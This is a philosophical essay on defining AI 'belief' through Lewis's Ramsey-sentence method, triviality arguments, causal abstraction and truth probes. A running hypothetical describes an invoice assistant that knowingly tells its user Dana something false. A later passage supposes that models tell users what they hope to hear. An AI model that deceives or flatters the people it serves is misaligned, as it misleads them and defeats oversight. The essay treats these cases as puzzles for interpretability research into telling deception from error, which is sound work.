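The left-hand column below gives a four-sentence theory of Dana's assistant. The letter p stands for either "the invoice was paid" or "the invoice is unpaid", and q for something the assistant could bring about. The right-hand column replaces the new terms, "registers", "believes" and "wants", with variables.

| | The theory | With variables |
|---|---|---|
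| 1 | Opening a record that lists p usually causes the assistant to register p. | Opening a record that lists p usually causes the assistant to be in state x towards p. |
| 2 | Registering p usually causes it to believe p. | Being in x towards p usually causes it to be in y towards p. |
| 3 | An instruction to bring about q usually causes it to want q. | An instruction to bring about q usually causes it to be in z towards q. |
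| 4 | When Dana asks, believing p and wanting her to have a true answer cause it to say p. Believing p and wanting her to have a false answer cause it to say the opposite. | When Dana asks, being in y towards p and in z towards her having a true answer cause it to say p. Being in y towards p and in z towards her having a false answer cause it to say the opposite. |

"Says" is an old term here, because we know which words the assistant produces and what they mean in Dana's English. Anyone who shares Quine's doubts about meaning could write "outputs the words 'The invoice was paid'" instead.

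The Ramsey sentence is: "There are three states, x, y and z, for which the four sentences in the right-hand column are true." The definition of "believes" that results is:

*The assistant believes p if and only if it is in y towards p, where x, y and z are the only three states, in that order, for which the four sentences in the right-hand column are true.*

Suppose an engineer finds three patterns of activations, and only three, that stand in these relations. She can then examine the run in which the assistant told Dana that the invoice was paid. If the second pattern was in its "paid" form, the assistant believed what it said and had misread the record. If it was in its "unpaid" form, and the third pattern was directed at Dana having a false answer, the assistant deceived her. Dana could not tell by asking questions whether the assistant was mistaken or hostile.

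The engineer would not have to stipulate that the pattern is the belief, because she could infer it. Lewis argues that a mental state is by definition whatever occupies a certain causal role, so when scientists discover that a particular physical state occupies that role, it follows that the two are the same state. An engineer who had only a probe needed a way to identify belief independently of the probe. The theory provides one, because she can intervene on the network to find out which pattern has the role.

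The definition also keeps the meaning of "believes" the same across models. One network may use a pattern at its twentieth layer and another a pattern at its fortieth, but both patterns count as belief if they have the same role. Lewis allows that different states may occupy the same role in different species, or even in different people.

Uniqueness is harder to secure. If the pattern at layer 20 causes a similar one at layer 21, and both help to cause the reply, either could serve as y. "Believes" would then name nothing under Lewis's rule. The engineer could avoid this by treating the whole series of patterns as one state, or by adding sentences to the theory that only one pattern satisfies. According to *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, strengthening a theory reduces the risk that several things realise it but increases the risk that nothing does.

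### Why this circle is harmless

The theory explains "believes" and "wants" partly in terms of each other, so defining them one at a time would be circular. The definition avoids this by replacing all three mental terms with variables at once, which leaves only those variables and the old vocabulary.

The same procedure works on Stalnaker's definitions of belief and desire, each of which uses the other term. Together, the definitions form a small theory of two states, and we can replace the words "belief" and "desire" with variables.

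Lewis points out that definitions can be correct even if they are useless to a beginner. For example, we might define the sensation of red as the state that red things tend to cause in people who look at them, and red as the property that tends to cause that sensation. Both definitions may be right, but someone who understood neither term could not learn them from the pair.

It may seem that Quine's circle is harmless for the same reason. To find out, we can write his family of terms as a theory too:

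- Two predicates are synonymous if and only if the sentence "All and only Fs are Gs", with the predicates in place of F and G, is analytic.
- A sentence is analytic if and only if it is a logical truth or swapping synonyms can turn it into one.
- "Necessarily, S" is true if and only if S is analytic.

Read as three separate definitions, these sentences are circular, because they explain each term through the others. Replacing "synonymous", "analytic" and "necessarily" with variables removes the circularity, but then more than one reading makes the theory true. In the language of the three animals, for example, we can treat "has a heart" and "has a kidney" as simple predicates and read "synonymous" as "true of the same things". "All and only creatures with a heart are creatures with a kidney" then counts as analytic, because swapping one predicate for the other turns it into "All and only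 creatures with a heart are creatures with a heart". All three sentences of the theory are true on this reading. They are also true if we call a simple predicate synonymous only with itself, but then the sentence about hearts and kidneys is not analytic.

So the theory has at least two realisations, and they differ on the pair that Quine used. By Lewis's rule, its three terms therefore name nothing. On this view, the family is flawed because its members are linked closely to one another and only loosely to anything else. With his questions to Karl, Carnap tried to add a link from synonymy to what speakers are disposed to say. Three of the four sentences about the assistant already have such links, to records, instructions and replies.

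### When a theory fixes its terms

Giving "synonymous" two readings that both fit the theory is an example of Padoa's method, which logicians use to show that a theory does not define a term. They describe two situations in which the theory is true and the old terms apply to the same things, but the new term applies to different things. In the 1950s the logician Evert Beth proved that for a large class of theories, if no such pair of situations exists, the theory implies a definition of the new term.

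The theorem applies to first-order theories, which use "every" and "some" to generalise about objects but not about sets or properties of them. Van Benthem (2025), in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*, states it using two notions of definability. A theory *implicitly* defines a predicate P if any two models of the theory that have the same objects, and agree on all the old terms, also agree on P. A model here is a situation in which the theory is true. The theory *explicitly* defines P if it implies a sentence of the form

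for every x, Px if and only if φ(x),

where φ contains only old terms. If there is an explicit definition, P is obviously fixed once the old terms are. Beth showed that the converse is also true.

For a small example, let the objects be Dana's invoices, and let the new predicate be "the assistant believes it was paid".

1. If an invoice's record is legible, the assistant believes the invoice was paid if and only if the record lists it as paid.
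2. If the record is illegible, the assistant does not believe the invoice was paid.

Once we know which records are legible and what they list, we know which invoices the assistant believes were paid. The theory therefore implies an explicit definition, which is easy to find in this case: the assistant believes an invoice was paid if and only if its record is legible and lists it as paid.

If we drop the second sentence and invoice 7 has an illegible record, the remaining sentence is true whether or not the assistant believes that invoice 7 was paid. The theory then does not settle whether the term applies, so it cannot imply a definition of the term.

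Van Benthem gives a theory that leaves a term open in a more limited way. Adapted to the invoices, the theory is that the ones the assistant believes are paid are either exactly those listed as paid or exactly those not listed as paid. An engineer could be in this position if she had found a pattern with two forms but did not know which form corresponded to "paid".

The theory with both sentences fixes its term, but it also implies that the assistant can never misread a legible record. Adding replies to the old vocabulary would not remove the general difficulty. Suppose a first-order theory settles what a system believes once we know how it responds to inputs. By a stronger version of Beth's theorem, which van Benthem also states, the theory then implies a behavioural definition of belief, in terms of inputs and responses. A structural definition can therefore separate assistants that respond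 alike only if its theory leaves open what they believe until we add facts about their inner states. The theory of registering, believing and wanting can do this, because "causes" is one of its old terms and applies to states inside the assistant.

Van Benthem remarks that observable facts seldom fix the theoretical terms of an empirical theory. This need not be a problem for Lewis, because he does not restrict the old terms to observation. Lewis also requires less than Beth's condition of implicit definability, which is that the theory has at most one realisation whatever the facts in the old vocabulary are. Lewis requires only that it in fact has exactly one. If the detective had said that X saw Y give Z a candlestick while the three were alone in the billiard room at 9:17, his story could not be true of two sets of people. The story he actually told might be true of two sets, and his listeners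 would have to investigate to find out.

### Too many believers or too few

Even a spreadsheet with three cells can satisfy the four-sentence theory. The first cell copies the invoice's status from the record, the second copies the first, and the third holds "true answer" or "false answer", depending on someone's instructions. A formula then displays either the status in the second cell or its opposite, depending on the third. By our definition, this spreadsheet believes that the invoice is unpaid, and it deceives Dana when the third cell holds "false answer".

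Ned Block called this fault liberalism. In 1978 he imagined the people of China exchanging radio messages so that together they filled the roles of a single mind's inner states. He argued that functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by their roles, would imply that the whole arrangement had a mind. He mainly doubted whether it would have conscious experiences, so the example is a weaker objection to definitions of belief. He used "chauvinism" for the opposite fault of denying mental states to a system because it works differently from us.

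We can exclude the spreadsheet by adding claims to the theory, such as that believers draw conclusions from several beliefs together, change their minds when they meet contrary evidence, and use one belief for many purposes. But each added claim may also exclude something that does have beliefs, so we need a principle for choosing which to add. The main possible sources are everyday platitudes, scientific human psychology, and a theory written for AI systems.

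### Platitudes and human psychology

*AI Wellbeing* applies Lewis's method to language agents, programs that combine a language model with files of observations, plans and goals. Its main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent kept its memories as English sentences. The program selected the relevant ones and passed them to a language model, which wrote a plan for the day. One agent, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents and asked which activities they would like.

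In such an agent, a sentence in the memory file plays the role of a belief, and a sentence that begins "You desire that" plays the role of a desire. The designers built the files to function as the platitudes describe, so *AI Wellbeing* concludes that Lewis's theory seems to predict "more or less directly" that the agents have beliefs and desires. This is persuasive as long as the files do function that way. A language model might ignore a sentence in its memory, or act on contradictory information from its training. Someone could test this by changing a sentence and checking whether the agent's plans change to match.

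The answer may be different if we take the theory from the science of human cognition, as psychofunctionalism does. *AI Wellbeing* notes that a psychofunctionalist may deny that language agents have beliefs, because their internal workings differ so much from ours. It also notes that Block accused such views of chauvinism.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes a network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 to do modular addition, the kind in which 9 + 5 makes 2 on a twelve-hour clock. The network first memorised examples. Later in training it began to map the numbers onto a circle and add them there, a general method that gave correct sums for pairs it had not seen. If "adding" meant going through the steps psychologists find in people, such as recalling sums and carrying digits, this network would not be adding. It seems more reasonable to say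 that it adds in an unusual way, and a theory of belief should likewise allow for unusual ways of believing.

In Lewis's scheme, we can still use human psychology to find out which states occupy the role of belief in people. But the role does not come from human psychology, just as finding out that Plum is X did not change X's role in the detective's story.

### Belief without desire

The platitudes are harder to apply to language models than to Smallville, because nobody designed the models' inner states to fit them. Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question in two. They first argue that language models have internal representations of the world by the standards of the leading philosophical theories. On their account, the models' activations carry information, affect what the models do, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and acquired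 their content through selection in training. The evidence includes the Othello experiment and 2025 work that traced chains of steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When that model wrote poetry, features for rhyming words became active before it wrote the line leading up to them.

Goldstein and Levinstein think it is an open question whether models also have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can alter what a model does. Agents that write software are better candidates, since they divide a task into steps, test their code and revise the plan when it fails. But their goals come from the user's prompt, and many begin each session with no memory of the last. Pre-training, later training, system instructions and user requests all influence their behaviour, with no clear order of priority.

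This uncertainty about desire also affects belief, because Lewis's method defines mental terms together, each as the name of one member of a single sequence of states. If nothing in a model has the role of wanting, then no sequence realises the theory, and "believes" names nothing in that model, however well it represents the world. The absence of desire is also too large an error for a near-realisation, unlike the detective's wrong time, because so many of the platitudes about belief involve desire. Someone who thinks that language models have beliefs but no desires therefore needs a different theory, in which the role of belief does not depend on desire.

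Goldstein and Levinstein consider two replies to the evidence of instability. One is that every conversation produces a separate agent, with its own beliefs and desires. The platitudes would then have to be true of a conversation rather than of the network. The other is that a model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things in different conversations because it doesn't always say what it believes. That would make it like the flattering assistant, which said "paid" because Dana hoped to hear it. The replies lead to different predictions, since if a model's goal is to please the user, its answers should vary with what the user seems to want, and not simply with the wording.

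### A theory written for AI systems

Goldstein and Levinstein also mention, but do not pursue, the possibility that language models differ so much from familiar minds that our concepts don't determinately apply to them. In that case, they suggest, we might do better to design new concepts.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers conditions for representation that could form part of a new theory. They apply to any organised physical system, whether a person, a fish or a neural network. An internal state R represents a feature z if R carries information about z, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to z, and R plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances don't disrupt it.

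The information condition is easy to meet. Yetman measures information by how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R),

where H(z) is the uncertainty about z, and H(z | R) is what remains once we know R. If half of Dana's invoices are paid, there is one bit of uncertainty about each. An activation that always matches the record removes all of it, and so carries one bit about what the record lists. This is equally true of a trace that the word "unpaid" leaves in a part of the network that has no effect on the reply. The other conditions exclude such a trace.

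Yetman does not also require representations to lead to success. Someone who follows a map of Toronto while holding it the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but is still using a map. This matters for deception because an assistant can then count as representing an invoice as unpaid even if it consistently tells Dana that it was paid.

Yetman does not claim that states of this kind are beliefs. A theory of belief for AI systems would also have to cover how these states combine with goals, how long they last, and what makes them change. Someone adding these details might write in whatever current models happen to do, so that the models qualify automatically. The word "belief" in that theory would name something in the models, but we would have no reason to think it was what Dana's colleagues were arguing about.

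*How to Define Theoretical Terms* suggests a way to check whether a theory written for AI systems is still about belief. Lewis asks whether words like "electron" change their meaning each time scientists revise their theories. One answer he considers is that a term keeps its original meaning as long as the things that satisfy the revised theory also nearly satisfy the original. By this standard, the theory for AI systems is still about belief if the states it picks out nearly satisfy the everyday platitudes.

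The platitudes therefore seem the best starting point. We can then use empirical work on people and on AI systems to find out what, if anything, occupies the role in each. We still have to decide which platitudes need not be true of every believer. We can drop "People who believe it is raining take an umbrella" for something without a body. It is harder to give up the platitude that a believer's view about an invoice stays the same when somebody rephrases the question. However long the list of platitudes is, it helps only if we can rule out contrived ways of dividing a network into states that happen to fit it.

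## What a place in a theory leaves open

Under Lewis's method, "belief" names whatever occupies a certain place in a theory. If anything can count as a state and any list of pairs can count as a relation, almost every system contains something that occupies that place.

### Four objects on a desk

Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, raised this problem for Bertrand Russell's claim in *The Analysis of Matter* that we know only the structure of the physical world. On Russell's view, we can know that the world's parts stand in some relation with a certain pattern, but not what the relation is. Newman replied that this amounts to little more than knowing how many things there are.

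Four states are enough to show why. Suppose the assistant is hostile. It registers that the invoice is unpaid, which leads it to believe so. That belief, together with a desire to misinform Dana, leads it to say "paid". Now remove the content from this theory, including the words "leads to":

*There are four things and a relation R. The first bears R to the second, the second and the third each bear R to the fourth, and R holds in no other case.*

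Dana has a lamp, a mug, a stapler and a calendar on her desk. Let R hold between the lamp and the mug, the mug and the calendar, and the stapler and the calendar. R is only a list of three pairs, but the sentence requires nothing more, so it is true of the desk, and the mug has the place of the belief. We could assign the four places in 24 ways, with a new list of pairs for each, and each object would have the place of the belief in six of them. The sentence would be false only if there were fewer than four things.

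Votsis reports in *Is Structure Not Enough* that this argument went almost unnoticed until 1985, when Demopoulos and Friedman revived it in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*.

Newman anticipated the objection that R is not a real relation because we made it up. In a passage that *Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited* quotes, he says that Russell's defender will have to give up the distinction between real and fictitious relations for one between "important" and "trivial" relations, which is much harder to defend. The paper proposes to replace importance with historical order, so that a construction copied from an earlier theory ranks below that theory. The list of pairs on Dana's desk would then rank low, since we wrote it by looking at the theory of the assistant.

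Newman's argument is strongest when a theory keeps no words with a fixed meaning. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, says that if we replace every non-logical term with a variable, we know only how many things there are, but that this doesn't follow if we take the theory to single out one particular structure. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) likewise denies that a theory's Ramsey sentence, which replaces only its new terms with variables, is merely a claim about how many things there are. Lewis's version keeps the usual meanings of "causes", "record" and "says", so Dana's lamp cannot fill a role that requires it to cause her mug to do something.

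The Ramsey sentence for the assistant still begins "There are three states", however, and does not say what counts as a state.

### The rock and the automaton

In 1988, Hilary Putnam used this gap to argue that every ordinary object realises every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states by fixed rules.

Suppose an automaton waits, checks, waits and checks again, spending a second on each. A rock warming in the sun passes through four slightly different physical conditions in those four seconds. If we define "waiting" as being in the first or third condition and "checking" as being in the second or fourth, the rock goes through the automaton's states in the right order, and each condition helps to cause the next.

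This automaton has no inputs or outputs. If we add them, the rock no longer qualifies, because it does not answer questions. But Putnam argued that anything with the right inputs and outputs would then realise every automaton with those inputs and outputs. He concluded that functionalism, if it were correct, would imply behaviourism. Dana would then lose the advantage of a structural definition, which was supposed to distinguish a mistaken assistant from a hostile one even if they gave the same replies.

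In 1996 Chalmers answered that a mapping must also hold for what would have happened in other circumstances. The automaton's rules determine what it would do if someone interrupted it while it was waiting, whereas our definition of "waiting" for the rock covers only what the rock did in those four seconds. Chalmers also required a system's states to have components, each belonging to a separate part of the system. On this view, the assistant's belief and its desire must be in different parts, and changing one while the other stays the same must have the effects the theory predicts.

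In the 1980s Lewis proposed a different remedy. He argued that some properties are more natural than others, and that our words refer to the more natural ones where possible. For example, "being at 20°C" is more natural than "being in the first or third condition". This remedy would exclude the rock, but it is hard to apply to a language model because nobody has a list of the natural properties of activations. Chalmers's requirements are easier to test, because an experimenter can change part of a network and run it again.

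### Swapping activations between two runs

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use such experiments to say what it is for a network to carry out an algorithm. Their account relies on causal abstraction, a mapping from a network to a simpler algorithm under which interventions on the two have matching effects:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

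L is the network and H is the algorithm. On the left side of the equation, we apply an intervention i to the network, run the network, and use τ to translate the resulting states into states of the algorithm. On the right side, we use ω to translate i into an intervention on the algorithm, apply it, and run the algorithm. The equation means that the two results are the same.

An interchange intervention sets an inner variable to the value it would have had with a different input. Suppose we hypothesize that the assistant stores an invoice's status separately from the supplier's name and uses both to write its reply.

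1. We give it a record that lists Harlow Ltd's invoice as unpaid. This is the base run.
2. We give it a record that lists the invoice of another supplier, Orme, as paid. This is the source run, and we save the activations that are supposed to hold the status.
3. We repeat the base run, but replace those activations with the saved ones.
4. If the hypothesis is right, the assistant should now say that Harlow Ltd's invoice was paid. If it mentions Orme, we have moved more than the status.

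Repeating this for many pairs of records gives the interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of cases in which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

Trained networks rarely store a variable in its own separate neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects match in being the same or different. Two squares and two circles match, because the objects within each pair are the same, but two squares don't match a circle and a star. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers could not find these intermediate results in any set of neurons, but found them after rotating the space of activations. This is like describing positions on a map by how far north-east and south-east they are instead of how far north and east. The places don't move, but a road that runs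 north-east now lines up with an axis.

This kind of reversible redescription is called an alignment map. The experimenter applies it to the activations, swaps some of the new coordinates, and converts the result back. Geiger and colleagues say that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under some map from a suitable class. Their account therefore depends on which maps count as suitable.

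### When any map will do

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we allow every reversible map, any network implements any algorithm for the task it performs. Their proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
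- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- Without interventions, the network gives the same outputs as the algorithm.

They consider the first four reasonable for modern networks, though they note that the second and third can fail. The fifth only requires that the network does the task.

A swap replaces some coordinates from one run with those from another, usually giving a combination that no real input produces. The network's normal operation doesn't determine what this combination should mean, so we can choose a map that converts it back into activations that yield the output the algorithm predicts. The second assumption guarantees that the activations contain enough information to do this, and the third guarantees that suitable activations exist.

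Sutter and colleagues' theorem resembles Putnam's conclusion about automata with inputs and outputs, although they do not mention him. Geiger and colleagues note the connection and call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument, because it allows for causes, counterfactuals and separate components. If two algorithms give the same replies, but one describes a mistaken assistant and the other a hostile one, then each has a map under which every interchange intervention confirms it.

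Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps, because a proof that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it. They first trained small networks to judge whether pairs match, and compared three kinds of map: one that left the neurons as they were, one that rotated the activations, and a flexible non-linear one, which was a neural network with up to ten layers. With rotations, the two algorithms that compare pairs fitted the early layers much better than the third algorithm did. With the non-linear map, they fitted every layer almost perfectly. The most flexible maps also reached over 80 per cent accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

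The second task used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet non-linear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on untrained models of every size.

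These untrained models do not satisfy the fifth assumption, so the theorem does not cover them. The maps had learned to do the task themselves. Probing carries a similar risk, since a powerful enough probe can compute a property that the network never computes.

For the first task, the maps failed on an algorithm that copied the first object. None got much above 50 per cent, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small.

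### Many readings of one small network

Even without elaborate maps, several explanations can fit one network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one input is true.

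The previous section's theory of the assistant contains the same function. The assistant says "paid" if it believes the invoice was paid or wants Dana to have a false answer, but not if both are true. The table shows two ways to compute this. One checks whether at least one of the belief and the desire is present and whether at least one is absent, and outputs "paid" if both checks pass. The other checks whether only the belief is present and whether only the desire is present, and outputs "paid" if either check passes.

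| Believes "paid" | Wants a false answer | At least one | Not both | Only the belief | Only the desire | Says |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | yes | no | no | "unpaid" |
| yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | "paid" |
| no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | "paid" |
| yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | "unpaid" |

Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways. They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that do the whole task alone. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical steps, or 45,543 interpretations in all. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' inner steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

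As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four functions.

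These are toy networks, and nobody can make such lists for a language model. But Méloux and colleagues searched the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 circuits. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should explain why.

Under Lewis's strict rule, a term that could name any of several things names nothing, so with this many acceptable explanations, "belief" would seem to name nothing in the assistant. Still, the answer to Dana's question would be the same under many of them. The two procedures in the table start from the same belief and the same desire and differ only in how they combine them. The answer would also be the same under two explanations that locate the belief in different neurons, as long as both sets of neurons always had the same content. We could therefore relax Lewis's rule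 and say that the assistant believes the invoice is unpaid if it has that belief under every acceptable explanation.

That would not help if the assistant is mistaken according to one acceptable explanation and hostile according to another. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that matching effects under intervention do not show where in a network each of the algorithm's variables is represented. To choose between the two explanations, we need further limits on which explanations are acceptable.

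### Which limits we can justify

Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations. One reason to do so is that a layer of a network begins by multiplying and adding the numbers it receives, so it can easily use information laid out linearly. The Pythia experiments also give this restriction some support. As the largest model learned to continue sentences about Juana and Kristi, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own, while the most flexible map was near-perfect throughout. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn this impression into an argument, and they cite evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly.

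Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a language model. The neuron registers whether the subject of a sentence is male or female, but it has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. The model also has a separate direction in its activations that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the neuron and this direction into a single coordinate. Swapping that coordinate between a sentence about a man and one about a woman then changes "is" to "are", as if the model used gender to choose the verb.

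They found such a "parasite feature" in a real model, Pythia-1B, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They found another in Llama 3.1 8B that seemed to record whether to carry a one, a plausible part of how the model adds. Copying it from "18 + 11", which needs no carrying, into "27 + 64" could change the answer from 91 to 81. But when they deleted the two dimensions involved, the model still got 98.8 per cent of its sums right, compared with 99.1 per cent before. The model therefore probably didn't depend on the feature, although networks sometimes compensate for damage.

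The same thing could happen with Dana's assistant. The word "unpaid" in a record might leave a trace that the assistant never uses, and a separate direction might control whether it says "paid". A linear map could join them, and interchange interventions would then seem to show that the assistant consults what it knows about the invoice and then says the opposite.

A better limit is to require the mapping to work on inputs that were not used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues tested a mapping on sentences with names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low. Geiger and colleagues explain why this matters with the example of a child who compares shapes and faces. If she does this by checking whether the members of each pair are the same, she should also succeed with arrows that point up or down. An algorithm that describes how she actually does the task predicts this, but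 a mapping fitted only to the shapes and faces does not.

Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that a network implements an algorithm under any reversible map, even a contrived one, because the map would let us control the network's outputs. They add that such a claim may explain very little, and that what counts as a good explanation depends on what we want to predict, including how the network will respond to further training.

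This gives us a reason other than taste to prefer some mappings for the assistant. Engineers want to know, for example, whether improving how it reads records will stop the false replies. If a mapping has supported correct predictions about repairs, new record layouts and deletions, we have evidence that it describes the assistant's own workings. We would have no reason to expect a flexible map that imitates the algorithm to get these right. Several mappings may still pass these tests, and nobody has shown that the tests would always settle the question about Dana's assistant.

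### Starting points in Ohio

Even if we solve the problem of mappings, we still have to decide which sentences belong in the theory that defines "belief". Suppose two researchers, Ines and Tom, accept all the same sentences about beliefs, including "Reading a record usually causes a belief about its contents" and "A belief stays the same when someone rephrases the question". Ines uses both sentences to define the word. Tom uses only the first and regards the second as a fact about how human beliefs behave. They then study a model that takes in what it reads but gives different answers when the question is reworded. Ines says it has no beliefs, and Tom says it has unstable ones, although they agree about every activation and every reply.

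Their dispute is about which sentences are true by definition, and Quine rejected the distinction between those sentences and other truths. He considered the idea that analytic statements follow from a language's rules, and compared these rules with postulates, the statements from which a piece of mathematics starts. We can pick out the postulates if someone lists them, but if we have only the true statements of a theory, asking which of them are postulates is, Quine says, "as meaningless as asking which points in Ohio are starting points". A statement is a postulate only relative to an inquiry that begins with it, just as Columbus is a starting point only for someone who sets out from there.

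If no sentence is special, we might let all of them define the word. This view, called meaning holism, holds that a term's meaning depends on all the sentences or inferences it takes part in. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore examined it in their 1992 book *Holism*. They were concerned with an argument for it that runs roughly as follows.

1. The meaning of a word depends on at least some of the inferences that people make with it.
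2. Without a distinction between analytic and synthetic sentences, there is no principled way to say which inferences matter and which do not.
3. So either all of them matter or none do.

If every inference matters to a word's meaning, people who differ about anything connected with belief mean different things by "belief". Ines and Tom would not disagree about the model, because they would be talking about different states. Tom also could not change his mind about whether beliefs survive rephrasing, because his new view would be about a different state. A psychological law such as "People act on their beliefs about what will get them what they want" would be of little use, because it is useful only if many people can share a belief, and hardly any two people make all the same inferences. Fodor and Lepore took these consequences as a reason to doubt that a word's meaning depends on inferences,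 and to look for an account on which it does not.

### Near misses and weighted conditions

For Lewis, inferences can matter to what a term refers to without every difference in inference changing the referent, because he does not require a theory to fit perfectly. He calls a close but imperfect fit a near-realisation. The detective's story could still be about Plum, Peacock and Mustard even if it gave the wrong time for the bomb. Likewise, if the same state in the model comes closest to fitting both Ines's theory and Tom's, and comes close enough, both are talking about that state, and Ines can be wrong about whether it survives rephrasing.

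Allowing a state to fit its role imperfectly also lets us say that the state is sometimes wrong. Suppose the assistant has a state that responds correctly to the words "paid" and "unpaid", except that in records with one unusual layout it responds to "unpaid" as it does to "paid". If this state means "the record lists the invoice as paid", it is wrong about those records. But we could also interpret it as "the record lists the invoice as paid, or as unpaid in the unusual layout". That meaning fits the state perfectly, but it implies that the assistant never misreads a record. Geiger and colleagues point out that to speak of misrepresentation at all, we sometimes have to prefer a simpler algorithm that fits a network slightly less well.

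One way to decide how closely a state must fit a theory's description of belief is to treat "belief" as a word for a cluster of conditions with different weights. A state counts as a belief if the conditions it meets make up a large enough share of the total weight. The table compares a language model with the three-cell spreadsheet from the previous section, using invented weights.

| Condition | Weight | Language model | Spreadsheet |
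|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence causes the state | 3 | yes | yes |
| The state combines with goals to cause actions | 3 | yes | yes |
| It combines with other such states in reasoning | 2 | yes | no |
| It survives a rephrased question | 2 | no | no |
| It lasts beyond one conversation | 1 | no | no |

The model scores 8 out of 11, or 73 per cent, and the spreadsheet 6 out of 11, or 55 per cent. If the threshold is two thirds, the model has beliefs and the spreadsheet doesn't. Suppose Ines raises the weight of surviving a rephrased question from 2 to 4. The model's score falls to 8 out of 13, or 62 per cent, so it no longer has beliefs. The spreadsheet drops to 46 per cent and still fails. A person who met all five conditions would pass with any weights.

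So no single condition has to be true by definition, and people who weight the conditions somewhat differently will still agree that people have beliefs and spreadsheets don't. Bennett's suggestion for ranking sentences, by how much else we would have to give up if we rejected them, can help set the weights. If we dropped the condition that beliefs combine with goals to cause actions, we could no longer use beliefs to explain what anyone does. If we dropped the condition that beliefs outlast a conversation, we would lose much less. This method does not produce exact weights, and it may not settle how much rephrasing should count.

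The structural definition therefore avoids part of Quine's objection. The substitution test needed a word such as "necessarily", which Quine thought we could not explain without "analytic". The structural definition uses "causes" instead. Quine would have doubted that word too, because it involves claims about what would have happened otherwise. But an engineer can test such claims by changing a record or an activation, without knowing what "belief" means.

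She still has to decide which mappings to allow, which conditions to include and how much each should count, and no fact about the meaning of "belief" determines these choices. But they are not circular, because we can state them without using the word "belief" and defend them by what they help us predict. Quine himself allowed that "postulate" makes sense relative to a particular inquiry. If Ines and Tom each write down their conditions before testing the model, they can find out whether they disagree about the model or about how much each condition should count.

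They cannot claim to have discovered what the word meant all along. Their definitions are closer to Carnap's explications. If a model passes under Tom's weighting and fails under Ines's, there may be no further fact about whether it has beliefs, just as Quine thought there was no further fact about which translation of "Gavagai" was right.

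## Looking for belief inside language models

The first researchers who looked for belief inside language models trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, and treated whatever the probes picked up as the model's beliefs. They did this without first writing down the conditions a state must meet to count as a belief.

### Probes that failed on "not"

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on labelled statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and got high accuracy on their own test sets. A method that Collin Burns and colleagues published in 2022 needed no labels. It searched the activations for a pattern in which a statement and its negation were opposites, since a model's beliefs ought to be consistent at least in that way.

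Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that both methods failed to generalise in very basic ways. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) gives an example. Azaria and Mitchell's statements contained no negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about what guessing would give. Some training on other negated sentences did not help. A probe that detected only whether "Paris" and "capital of France" go together would fail in this way, because they go together equally well in the false sentence.

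This failure does not show that the models had no beliefs, and neither does the argument that a language model can't know anything because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this argument confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, and people keep track of the truth about many things because it helps them do that. A model that predicts text about invoices may likewise do better if it keeps track of which ones are paid.

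But even a perfect truth probe would be evidence only that the activations carry information about truth. Yetman's conditions for representation also require the system to use that information.

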